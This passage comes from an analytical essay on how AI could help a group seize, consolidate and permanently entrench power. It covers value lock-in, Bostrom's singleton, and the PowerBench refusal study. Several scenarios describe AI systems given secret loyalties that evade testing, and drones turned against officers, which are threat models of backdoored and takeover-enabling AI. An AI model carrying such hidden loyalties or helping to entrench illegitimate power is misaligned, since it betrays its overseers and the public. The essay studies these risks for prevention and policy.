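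People might also choose to make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to change their beliefs and preferences precisely, most easily if they are digital. A religious zealot could become unable to doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Moderate people might face social pressure to make similar changes, such as giving themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of views that their community considers racist or communist. Some changes would also leave people unwilling to undo them. For example, someone who chose to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that preference, would be unlikely ever to reverse the choice.

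Such choices could add up without any coordination. Suppose people no longer age, and 1 percent of those with open minds fix their beliefs each year. After a century, 63 percent of the population would have fixed beliefs, and after five centuries more than 99 percent would. This might still fall short of global value lock-in. If people had committed to fifty rival creeds, the range of values would remain wide, although the number of followers each creed had at the start would strongly influence what came later.

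Finnveden and colleagues describe conditions under which values might stop changing even if nobody tried hard to fix them. People would no longer die of old age, there would be no major technologies left to invent, and anyone could easily give an AI system any goal and rely on it to keep that goal. AI systems would also be equally good at gaining money and power whatever their ultimate goals, so no set of values could steadily outcompete the rest.

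Toby Ord makes a similar distinction between three kinds of permanent dystopia. In the first, a small group forces its preferred world on everyone else. In the second, people want the world they have but are badly mistaken about how good it is. In the third, hardly anyone wants the world as it is, but people can't coordinate to change it. Only the first kind clearly requires rulers.

### Would an immortal ruler's values stay the same?

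MacAskill argues that a digital mind could keep exactly the same values for millions of years, given proper maintenance. But without deliberate effort to preserve its values, a mind that keeps learning may change, and immortality gives it more time to change. Suppose a ruler has a 2 percent chance each decade of fundamentally changing their outlook. The chance that they change at least once is about 6 percent over thirty years in power and 87 percent over a thousand.

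A ruler could prevent this by fixing their beliefs with the same technology as the zealot. A digital ruler could instead return to an old backup every few years, but a slanted briefing could then mislead them as easily as it could a reloaded AGI.

Rulers might also wait a long time before fixing their beliefs. If a ruler has a 2 percent chance each decade of fundamentally changing their beliefs and a 1 percent chance of permanently fixing whatever they then believe, the odds are about two to one that a change comes first. Permanent rule would still lead to fixed values in this example, but we could not reliably predict them from the values the ruler held on taking power.

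### Would the machines bind the ruler too?

Fixed values don't necessarily keep the ruler in charge either. If the machines are instructed to obey the ruler, the ruler can still change the society's values. Finnveden and colleagues describe this type of arrangement as stable against everything except some people's choices. If the machines are instead instructed to enforce a particular doctrine, the ruler is bound by it too.

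Suppose the deputy minister who seized the capital with drones became president and later ordered the drones never to allow an opposition party, no matter who asked. At eighty, the president has a change of heart and wants to hold free elections. The drones would have to treat the president like any other rebel. The president would remain in office but have no more say over elections than anyone else in the country.

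Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build a highly stable institution with a goal they couldn't later change. But a ruler might have practical reasons to do it. If machines obey the ruler's every word, a kidnapper could use them by coercing the ruler, and a relative could use them by manipulating the ruler in old age. Allies might also demand rules that the ruler can't change. Dictators have always struggled to share power because nobody could hold them to their promises, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems with suitable goals could make promises binding. A ruling coalition that was still strong enough to insist could obtain a permanent agreement that left the ruler in office with limited power.

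### Could some value lock-in be good?

Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make a few things permanent, such as basic human rights. They also argue that some permanence may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values. They are most sympathetic to an institution that resists all influences except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Groups with different values could jointly design its AI systems to enforce a compromise.

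Critics can reply that nobody is entitled to make this choice for everyone who will ever live. Future people can't consent to it, and past generations would often have chosen badly. For example, the American constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade any amendment to that clause until then. Some of the clause's supporters would probably have made it permanent if they'd had machines that could enforce it forever.

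Being confident in one's values doesn't answer this objection. MacAskill notes that it can seem morally reckless not to lock in one's values, since a fascist regime might take over later, but that a fascist could say the same about the risk of liberal democracy. Whichever group had gained enough power would get to decide, and having power is little evidence that its values are right.

Supporters of benign lock-in can answer that leaving everything open is also a choice made for future people, who would have to live with whatever a less scrupulous group locked in. This is a good argument for protecting the ability to change course, but even that requires contested decisions. A permanent right to vote needs rules about whether a million copies of one digital person get a million votes and whether a majority may abolish elections. It would also permanently overrule people who believe that scripture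 should take precedence over elections.

Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution open to votes or moral reflection might need some of the same methods as one that locks in a specific ideology. Developing those methods for a good purpose could therefore also help people who want to misuse them. A narrow ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation is easier to defend than a permanent constitution, because it rules out far fewer of the futures that later generations might want.

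## Why do theories of a single dominant power treat winning it as keeping it?

Some writing about advanced AI goes straight from one group's victory over its rivals to the fate of civilisation, with little about what the group would have to do in between. Much of this reasoning follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the terms "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage". The jump comes partly from how he defined a singleton, and partly because he was mostly thinking about an AI that takes over the world for itself. Such an AI wouldn't need to choose an heir or keep generals happy.

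### What the two terms mean

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy and can control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that quietly enforces a few rules, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't count if independent space colonies lay within reach, because it would still have potential rivals.

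In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The lead required depends on the period. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An advantage can also stop being decisive within a few years if rivals catch up.

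The phrase "any threat" in the definition of a singleton is ambiguous. Suppose a government defeats its last rival in 2060 and controls every army on Earth. If a singleton must only be able to prevent the threats of its own time, this government qualifies, but an invention nobody has thought of yet might bring it down in 2160. If a singleton must be able to prevent every threat that will ever arise, it lasts forever by definition, but then nobody in 2060 could know whether the government was a singleton. Anyone who uses the first standard to decide who has won, and the second to decide how long the winner will rule, has assumed permanence without arguing for it.

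Bostrom doesn't seem to require that a singleton keep its power permanently. He writes that one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. His readers haven't always separated winning power from keeping it. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) online discussion of his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, one commenter described a singleton as an entity that "has attained and keeps ultimate power in society".

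### From a lead to the long-run future

Bostrom argues roughly that a project gains a decisive strategic advantage, uses it to suppress its competitors and so forms a singleton, whose goals then shape the long-run future. In one of the book's examples, a project that is a few months ahead at the critical moment could turn its lead into permanent control by disabling the other projects. This combines seizure, consolidation and entrenchment in a single move, but each step needs its own premise.

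| Step | What must be true | How Bostrom supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Rivals can't copy, steal or destroy its technology in time | He argues at length from the possible speed of AI progress and from past technology races |
| It suppresses its competitors | It recognises its advantage, decides to use it and finds every serious rival | He treats this as a separate question and gives reasons on both sides |
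| It forms a singleton | The winners stay united and nobody under them can overthrow them | He argues that an AI which is one unified agent would have no factions |
| The singleton shapes the long-run future | It survives new threats and keeps its goals | He gives several partial arguments, some of which assume that opposition has ended |

Bostrom's arguments for durability concern different dangers. In the 2005 article, he observes that other countries limit the damage a bad government can do. They may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of this could happen in a world with only one power. He presents this as a drawback of singletons, but it is also a good reason to expect them to last longer than ordinary states. The absence of other countries gives no protection, however, against a split among the rulers.

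For internal threats, the book relies on an idea from Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*: a state could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one carefully tested brain emulation, and regularly replace them with fresh copies.

Bostrom also argues that most agents have a reason to protect their goals, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if its future self still wants it. But he adds that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect permanent rule from an AI with a definite goal than from a human ruler.

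Bostrom worries least about natural dangers. He imagines a "wise" singleton that is patient, careful about risks to its survival, internally united and free of outside opponents. He thinks it would need no more technology than humanity has today to survive and eventually settle much of the reachable universe. He may well be right, but his argument assumes there is no opposition, and getting to that point is most of what a human ruler would have to do.

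In a note in the book, Bostrom goes further in separating winning power from keeping it. He suggests that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid inventions that would help rebels or make its collapse more destructive, so he evidently thought a singleton could collapse.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom uses these 49 months to ask what a government does with a large lead. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one.

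He describes two ways the United States could have tried to form a singleton. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike. Alternatively, the United States could have offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in exchange for a strong international authority. It tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology and uranium and thorium mining under a United Nations agency. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

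The United States neither dominated the world nor kept its nuclear monopoly. The lesson depends on whether its advantage was ever decisive, which commenters disputed in a discussion hosted by KatjaGrace. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly replacing the few bombs it had. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would only have encouraged Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

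If the sceptic is right, the nuclear monopoly never met Bostrom's definition, so it can't refute a theory about what happens when an advantage does meet it. The monopoly is still a problem for the theory, because people disagree even with hindsight about whether the only nuclear power could have ruled the world, and a president at the time could hardly have been sure. A project with a lead in AI might face the same doubt, and could lose its lead while it hesitated.

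A government that wants to suppress a rival also has to know how far the rival has got. The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test only afterwards, from radioactive samples that British and American weather aircraft collected on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials didn't believe the American nuclear monopoly had ended until they saw further evidence. By then a strike to preserve the monopoly would have come too late.

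Suppose the United States had struck in 1947 and won. Harry Truman would presumably still have left office, and voters would have chosen his successors. The country would have dominated the world, but no particular person or doctrine would have been secure. Bostrom himself notes that the scientists who built the bomb answered to the army, the army to the government, and the government to the electorate. To make their rule permanent, Truman's circle would have had to end this chain of accountability at home, and atomic bombs would have been little help with that.

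The Spanish conquests in the Americas, raised in the same discussion, are a better example of a small group that used its advantage. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, though the commenters disagreed about how much the conquerors owed to disease, hostages and local allies. Neither man ruled for long. Spanish rivals murdered Pizarro in Lima in 1541, less than nine years after he captured the Inca emperor. The Spanish crown held Peru for almost three centuries before losing it.

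### Would people with AI behave as an AI would?

Bostrom lists several things that might stop a human organisation from using a decisive strategic advantage to form a singleton, and argues that they would restrain a superintelligent AI much less. Not all of his reasons apply to people who control an AI.

One restraint is limited appetite. Bostrom remarks that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. On average, this gamble neither gains nor loses land, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. But suppose the value of territory to the state grows only with its square root, so that ten times the land is worth about 3.2 times as much. The state should then refuse the gamble unless its chance of winning is above

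1 / √10 ≈ 32%

An AI that valued each additional square kilometre as much as the one before would accept any chance of winning above 10 percent. Commanding that AI doesn't make a person value territory the same way. A president who already lives in a palace may have little to gain from a second continent, although people who fight their way to supreme power may want more power than most people do.

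Leaders may also refuse to cross certain lines, or may act as they think someone in their office should. AI wouldn't remove a leader's own scruples, but it could make other people's irrelevant by doing the work of officers who might have refused.

Uncertainty also restrains people. Revolutions often disappoint those who start them, so a sensible person hesitates before doing something irreversible and untried. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to foresee the consequences more clearly. A human leader could ask it for a forecast, but would have to trust the answer.

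Bostrom's last two points are about the harm a first strike would do and about internal conflict. A country with a large enough lead might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone, which would make a first strike far more tempting. This is just as true when people are in charge.

Internal conflict is different. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and exclude the other forty. But then thirty-five of the sixty could exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those could exclude the last fifteen. If everyone counts equally and each round leaves the smallest possible majority, the group shrinks like this:

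100 → 51 → 26 → 14 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 2

After seven rounds only two people are left. Members who foresee this have good reason to respect the existing rules and never start. A single unified AI doesn't have this problem because it has no members.

Bostrom uses the example to explain why a group might never attempt domination, but the same purges could follow a successful attempt, as part of consolidation. An AI army might leave only a handful of people with any power, and they could still turn on one another. If only one person could command the machines, nobody would be left to form a majority against that person. The regime would then depend on one human life, at least until the ruler found a reliable successor or a way to avoid death.

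People who control advanced AI would therefore be more likely than past governments to use a decisive advantage, mainly because they would have less to lose by doing so. But Bostrom's argument that the winner would stay united afterwards is much weaker for them. His book is chiefly about AI systems that escape human control, and the problem comes from applying its conclusion to a president or a chief executive.

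### Authors who keep the steps apart

Jess Riedel, another co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, proposed a definition of lock-in in 2021 that requires both an AGI singleton and stable values. The second condition matters because an AI system could govern the Earth without rivals for centuries while taking its instructions from a parliament that voters replace every five years. Such a singleton's policies, and the values behind them, could keep changing.

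*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines a different gap in the reasoning. It asks what else must be true for humanity to lose power when AI systems seize it for themselves. Bales argues that one side's gain isn't always the other's loss, because "power" has two meanings. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and it can grow for everyone at once, as when a researcher becomes rich by curing cancer and the patients recover. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and when someone holds it illegitimately, someone else always loses. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, so it doesn't establish that they will dominate people.

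The distinction helps to explain the limits of the nuclear monopoly. The bomb gave the United States an unmatched capacity to destroy cities, but it didn't get Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan.

Bales lists ten claims that bear on whether powerful AI would lead to a radically disempowered humanity. One is that AI will spend some time in a "Goldilocks zone", in which it is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. Another is that force will serve it better than trade. This may not hold, because war is expensive even for the winner, and in a world with several powerful AI systems, people could ally with some against others.

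Bales also suggests that the loss of power might be temporary. A system might control people while it was in the Goldilocks zone, then leave them alone once they could neither help nor threaten it, especially if its goals were modest. A human ruler with a fully automated state might also lose interest in running other people's lives, but would still have the machines and could take control again. In another of Bales's scenarios, people keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then govern itself but have almost no influence on the long-run future. Anyone who predicts "permanent control" should therefore specify what the winner would control.

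Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's assumptions hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. The paper doesn't cover how long a takeover would last, so even someone who accepted all ten claims would need a further argument that it would be permanent.

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), an essay by Bryan Caplan, gives reasons why a totalitarian world government could be permanent. Caplan argues that seeing richer countries weakened Soviet party members' faith. A world government would have no richer neighbours for its members to see, and it could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone.

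Even so, Caplan doesn't assume that a world government would be totalitarian and last. He gives a 5 percent chance, which he makes clear is a guess, that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He would lower this guess to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries never fell, and raise it to 25 percent if the number fell to one. By these estimates, having only one country would make the danger 250 times as great as keeping today's number, but a world government would still probably either not be totalitarian or not last.

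Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which a regime can cause without being permanent. A world dictatorship that ruled until a natural disaster wiped out humanity would count, even if it could in principle have fallen earlier. Ord would call the dictatorship a dark age if it instead collapsed after two hundred years and left people's prospects as good as before. A forecaster using this definition has to estimate both how long a regime would last and what condition it would leave the world in.

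### When the shortcut is reasonable

Treating victory as permanent does little harm when the winner has already solved the problems of keeping power. The winner would need to have no rivals and be able to prevent new ones, including in space. It would also need machines that stay loyal and a way to pass on power. If a theory claims that the winner's values will last, and not just its rule, the winner's goals would have to be stable too.

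Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that some group forms a singleton that meets these conditions, and that 95 percent of such singletons would last indefinitely. The chance of permanent rule is then 1.9 percent, and nobody can forecast such things accurately enough for the difference from 2 percent to matter. If only a quarter of such singletons would last, the chance is 0.5 percent, and treating winning power as keeping it overstates the chance of permanent rule fourfold.

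Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman openly skip the consolidation phase by starting from an institution that already dominates the world. This is a sensible way to study entrenchment, but it is not evidence that a group that seizes power would become such an institution.

Treating winning as keeping is also more reasonable for an AI that takes over the world for itself. If the AI is a single agent with stable goals, it has no allies to betray it and doesn't grow old, so defeating its last rival may well be enough to keep it in power. But this depends on how the AI works, since a takeover by several systems with different goals could end in the same quarrels as a human conspiracy.

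People deciding whether to let a company or government build an overwhelming lead in AI may be wise to plan as if the lead would become permanent, because they can't count on a second chance. The same assumption could be a serious mistake for people living under a ruler who has just seized one country. In the invented case of the deputy defence minister, two generals still commanded their own divisions a week after the coup. They telephoned each other, which they would have had no reason to do if they had believed that whoever controlled the capital's drones had already won for good.

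## Which recent models of AI-enabled power grabs separate the phases?

Theories of a single dominant power often don't distinguish between winning power and keeping it. Most accounts of AI and power from 2025 and 2026 do, but few treat consolidation as a problem with its own causes.

These accounts have different purposes. Stead and Hobbs (2026) wrote *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* to give researchers and policymakers a shared definition. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile to explain to people choosing careers why the problem matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* surveys the challenges that very fast technological progress could bring. Lamerton (2026), in *Here Are The Pathways*, lists ways AI could make a bad state of the world last, to guide the work of the organisation Formation Research. Kulveit, Douglas and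 colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it. Some writers on AI safety have borrowed the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political sources.

| Framework | Does it define seizure apart from the aftermath? | Does it explain how control survives insiders and rivals? | Does it require permanence? | Does it give separate causes for each phase? |
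|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stead and Hobbs | Partly, with coups spread over two components | Yes, as part of entrenchment | Yes | For gaining and keeping power, but not for consolidation |
| 80,000 Hours | Yes | Rivals and the public, but hardly insiders | No, though it thinks permanence likely | For gaining and keeping power, with little in between |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Partly | Briefly | No | Two lists that overlap |
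| Lamerton | No, coups are one pathway to lock-in | Mostly the public | Centuries or longer | No, causes go with pathways |
| Mann's four sources, applied to AI | No | Partly | No | By kind of power, not by phase |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nobody needs to seize anything | There may be no ruler to protect | Yes | Partly, for losing influence and failing to regain it |

### Three conditions and five mechanisms

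Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and this disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

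The components are conditions that must all hold. They resemble phases, but they needn't arrive in that order. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency among the mechanisms of entrenchment, yet the hospitals, banks and tax offices of most countries could come to depend on one company's AI years before its chief executive uses that dependency against anyone.

Seizure doesn't match any single component either. Acquisition mainly means gaining better access to AI models and chips, or a better position to profit from them, but it also covers an attacker who uses AI to overcome defenders and seize power. Coups and democratic backsliding appear under disempowerment. Consolidation has no component of its own, and most of what it involves appears among the five mechanisms of entrenchment.

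| Mechanism | What limited leaders before | Phase it mostly belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary leadership | Officers and officials, or a company's board and executives, could remove them | Consolidation |
| Human redundancy | They needed people's work, spending, military service and cooperation | Consolidation |
| Entrenched superiority | Rival countries or companies could challenge them | Consolidation, or entrenchment if the lead sustains itself |
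| Values lock-in | They died, or values changed | Entrenchment |
| Technological dependency | People could manage without the leader's AI systems | Either |

Grouping these five mechanisms together makes it hard to tell how secure a ruler is. The invented president with obedient machines but no agreed heir had at least one of them and probably two, yet if he had a stroke, the regime could still fall into civil war. Stead and Hobbs don't specify how many of the five a regime needs, or which. Technological dependency may not protect a particular ruler, since it favours whoever controls the systems, including a security chief who steals the command codes.

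Stead and Hobbs's definition is also about power over the whole world, so a dictator with complete control of the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people, wouldn't qualify unless the country went on to dominate others. Even China and India together have only about 35 percent.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 language models refuse requests that would shift power. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce someone else's power with no gain to the user, and 23.6 percent of requests to take power from someone else. For this last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when the target was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. The benchmark has no category for making power last, so a model that refused every power grab in it might still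 help a president draft a decree that no successor could repeal.

### Coups as one route among several

80,000 Hours warns that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. Its profile describes three routes to this outcome, which can reinforce one another. One is a power grab. Another is economic, where a company or country becomes rich enough to bypass existing institutions. The third is epistemic interference, the profile's term for anything that stops most people from understanding what is happening and acting together, such as secrecy or biased AI advisers. A power grab may come early or complete a process that wealth and control of information have nearly finished.

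In the profile's fictional scenario, AI company executives gain power without staging a coup. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and gains three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a second company, Paradox, could seize the council outright but don't need to, because their AI systems draft most of its proposals and filter the information its other members receive.

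The scenario shows that people can gain control without seizing it. It ends with executives from two companies sharing power, but doesn't explain what would stop some of them from pushing out the rest. Hadshar's reasons for expecting such a regime to last concern powerless citizens, a dictator's death and the absence of foreign enemies, not a quarrel among the few people in charge, which could still end it.

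The economic route can also give rivals a long time to react. If a country began with a quarter of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would take about 24 years to reach 99 percent of world output. Other countries could spend those years copying its technology, cutting off its supplies or threatening war. 80,000 Hours accepts that the leader would have to keep its monopoly on AI throughout. That is a problem of consolidation, even though nobody has seized a government.

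*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has separate headings for concentrating power and for locking in values, but the lists beneath them don't follow the phases. The list on concentrating power includes military coups, robot police that help an existing dictator suppress revolts, and "permanent dominance" for a country that claims minerals or sites for solar power before others see their value. The list on lock-in includes surveillance that finds dissenters, which is equally a tool for consolidating power. Some overlap is reasonable because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, some technologies both concentrate power and help lock in values. A leader with a loyal automated army, for example, needs fewer supporters and can more easily maintain the same values.

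Each of Mann's four sources of power can be used in any of the three phases. Military power, for example, could let a group surround parliament with robots, later replace officers who might rebel, and eventually leave behind machines that enforce the same rules after the ruler's death. Classifying power by source helps identify what a ruler lacks. A week after the coup, the deputy minister had military power in the capital but little economic or political power. The classification is less useful for judging what the ruler must do next, because a shortage of money might bring the regime down in a month or not for decades.

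### When nobody takes power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Rulers have always needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and a state also depends on officials and judges, who use their own discretion when they apply the law.

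AI could replace people in all these roles without anyone planning a takeover. A company that keeps people in charge of its investments may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals, so both have a reason to automate a little more. The effects also spread. For example, companies can use their growing wealth to lobby governments and shape public opinion in favour of further automation. By the time people object, the state may be able to predict and prevent their protests.

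Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that a dictator would share, although their paper is not a theory of power grabs and it would be unfair to fault it for having no account of generals or heirs. They expect that politicians may keep formal authority while they turn to AI to learn which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A dictator who governed this way could defeat every human rival and still decide very little. The pressure to rely on AI would probably be strongest on a ruler who has to keep up with other countries. A ruler without foreign rivals could accept slower, human decisions.

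Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide this route into steps: people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful control as a result, and then lose any realistic way to get it back. Handing over decisions doesn't by itself make the loss permanent, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument at every step, since "evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway".

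### A coup followed by surveillance

Lamerton's guide runs the phases together in its example of how a stable authoritarian regime could form. Someone gains access to the training of a widely used AI system and gives it a secret loyalty, which standard tests miss because it appears only in particular situations. Once the system runs critical infrastructure, this person uses it to seize political control, and then uses AI surveillance to make organised dissent almost impossible. Lamerton defines lock-in as stability for centuries or longer, but the example doesn't explain how the regime would last that long.

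Most dictators have been in more danger from their own insiders than from organised public dissent. In Lamerton's example, the engineers who planted the secret loyalty could blackmail the new ruler or plant another loyalty of their own. The army might refuse to accept the takeover, the ruler will eventually die, and other governments that use the same AI system would have an urgent reason to find out what was wrong with it.

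Suppose, with invented figures, that the ruler has a 90 percent chance of getting through the first ten years without falling to the public, a 60 percent chance of surviving insiders, and an 80 percent chance of surviving foreign powers. If these risks are independent, the chance of surviving all three is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 43 percent

A forecaster who considered only the public would put it at 90 percent, more than twice as high, before asking about the following centuries.

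Omitting the insiders also hides ways to resist. Lamerton pairs the example with two safeguards: audits for secret loyalties before a system is used, and laws against surveillance. The audits could prevent the seizure, but a ruler who had already seized power could repeal the laws. Neither safeguard would help an officer or engineer who wanted to stop the ruler in the first year.

Lamerton calls the taxonomy "somewhat arbitrary" and says that Claude helped to write the example scenarios, so this scenario shouldn't count as a considered theory of how dictators survive. The guide also mentions brain emulation and digital error correction as ways to make a regime last. Both preserve minds or information, but a ruler with perfectly preserved goals could still lose power to a disloyal engineer.

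### Reasons to study one phase or drop permanence

An author may have good reason to study just one phase. People who want to prevent a coup, for example, don't need to know who would succeed the dictator. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concentrated on how coups happen, and *AGI and Lock-in* started from an institution that already dominated the world. Such work becomes misleading only when someone uses evidence about one phase to support a conclusion about all three.

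Vagueness can also be deliberate. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about these risks could give ideas to people who want power, and considers safeguards harder to misuse than detailed descriptions of the threat. This is a better reason to omit new technical methods than to omit any discussion of generals, since political scientists have written openly for decades about how dictators protect themselves from coups.

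The strongest case against requiring permanence is that temporary tyranny can be terrible. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, before a Vietnamese invasion drove it from power. A similar regime with AI would not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, both because it would rule a small country and because someone could still remove it. Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that repression and severe inequality already kill people, but they reserve "extreme" for something more lasting and widespread.

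In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent of the gap between painless human extinction and a nearly ideal civilisation. One of their examples is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 percent of all resources. If value is proportional to resources, and the regime would waste its share of an otherwise nearly ideal future, the technology meets the test when good decisions could cut the chance of that seizure by ten percentage points. The test doesn't depend on permanence, so a global dictatorship can count even if a successful revolution remains possible but very unlikely. People who care only about the next few decades can apply the same test to those decades.

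Temporary regimes may matter even to people who care mostly about the distant future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that reducing existential risk should not be the only priority, because many actions can substantially affect the long-term future in other ways. For example, a tyranny that fell after thirty years might already have decided who owns the solar system's resources.

A definition that requires permanence excludes temporary tyrannies, and how much that matters depends on how far into the future its user is concerned with. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a tyranny that lasts thirty years and a 0.1 percent chance of one that lasts ten thousand. The shorter one accounts for 3 expected years of tyranny and the longer one for 10. Over the next fifty years alone, the shorter one still accounts for 3 but the longer one for only 0.05, so the temporary tyranny is sixty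 times as important to anyone concerned mainly with people alive today.

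## Could advanced AI turn the three phases into one step?

Two claims about advanced AI would, if true, justify treating the three phases as one event. The simultaneity claim is that all three would happen together, because the AI forces that seize power would also replace everyone whose help a ruler needs to keep it. The near-certainty claim is that the phases would happen at different times, perhaps decades apart, but that a group that seized power would almost always go on to consolidate and permanently entrench it.

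Consolidation and entrenchment can be nearly certain to follow a seizure of power even if they happen much later. If a group that seizes power has a 95 percent chance of consolidating it, and then a 95 percent chance of entrenching it, about nine in ten seizures become permanent. Attempting all three phases at once doesn't imply that they are likely to succeed. Plotters who try to replace the general staff, the police and the tax office in one night have more ways to fail than plotters who only surround parliament.

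The claims are connected because a new ruler is vulnerable until consolidation is complete. Of the 149 recent dictators in McGovern's study, 40 left office within a year. If that risk stayed constant, a ruler would have to consolidate power within about two months to have a 95 percent chance of staying in office that long. A ruler who took five years would have a 21 percent chance. AI could lower the risk or shorten the period, and arguments based on fast AI progress are mostly about shortening the period.

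### What each claim needs

| Condition | For the phases to happen together | For seizure to make the rest nearly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI | The systems that fight, police and administer all obey the group on the first day | Enough systems obey to protect the group while it builds more |
| Physical force and industry | The group can already run the state without unwilling people | The group can expand its forces faster than its opponents can organise |
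| A lead over rivals | Nobody could ever close it | It lasts until the group has contained its rivals |
| No outside intervention | No foreign power could reverse the takeover | Foreign powers hesitate, or the group can deter them, until it is too late |

Near-certainty is easier to achieve in every row because a group can meet its conditions over time, as in lock-in escape velocity, where each period of secure rule lets the group secure a longer one. Simultaneity also requires the plotters to have decided, before the seizure begins, who or what will command the machines after them. Otherwise, they will have seized and consolidated power without permanently entrenching it.

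The four conditions that either claim needs aren't independent, because AI good enough to design weapons could probably also run factories and widen its owner's lead. If they were independent, each would need a probability of about 97 percent for a 90 percent chance that all four hold. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a group has AI far beyond any human expert, and that each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding if the group has such AI and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Each condition's overall probability is then 42.5 percent. Multiplying the four probabilities together gives 3 percent, but the true chance that all four hold is about 25 percent. Most of that chance comes from the cases where the group has such AI, so a forecast depends heavily on how likely those cases are.

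### A company head with a hidden army

Suppose the head of an AI company has built a secret loyalty to themselves into the models that run most of a country's combat drones and its army's communications. The drones disarm the garrison and occupy the ministries while the communications network locks out the human officers. The company head has seized power and, within the same hour, completed much of the consolidation phase by removing the people best placed to take power back.

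The result depends on how much of the army the company supplies. Davidson expects a real automated army to run on hundreds of different systems. If a third of the drones came from other suppliers and still obeyed the generals, the attempt could lead to civil war. Even if the company controlled every drone, people would still run the ports and power stations unless AI had replaced them too. A few of the company's engineers might also know how to retrain the models.

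Success would also reveal the secret, and foreign armies and banks that used the company's models would rush to remove them. Security against foreign states would remain a separate problem. Entrenchment would too, because the company head is mortal and has no agreed heir.

### An elected leader who automates the state

Now suppose an elected president spends ten years automating the government. Machines that obey the presidency replace the border guards, then the riot police and finally most of the army, while AI takes over tax collection and much of the civil service. In the tenth year the president cancels an election. The supreme court rules against the cancellation, but nobody enforces the ruling.

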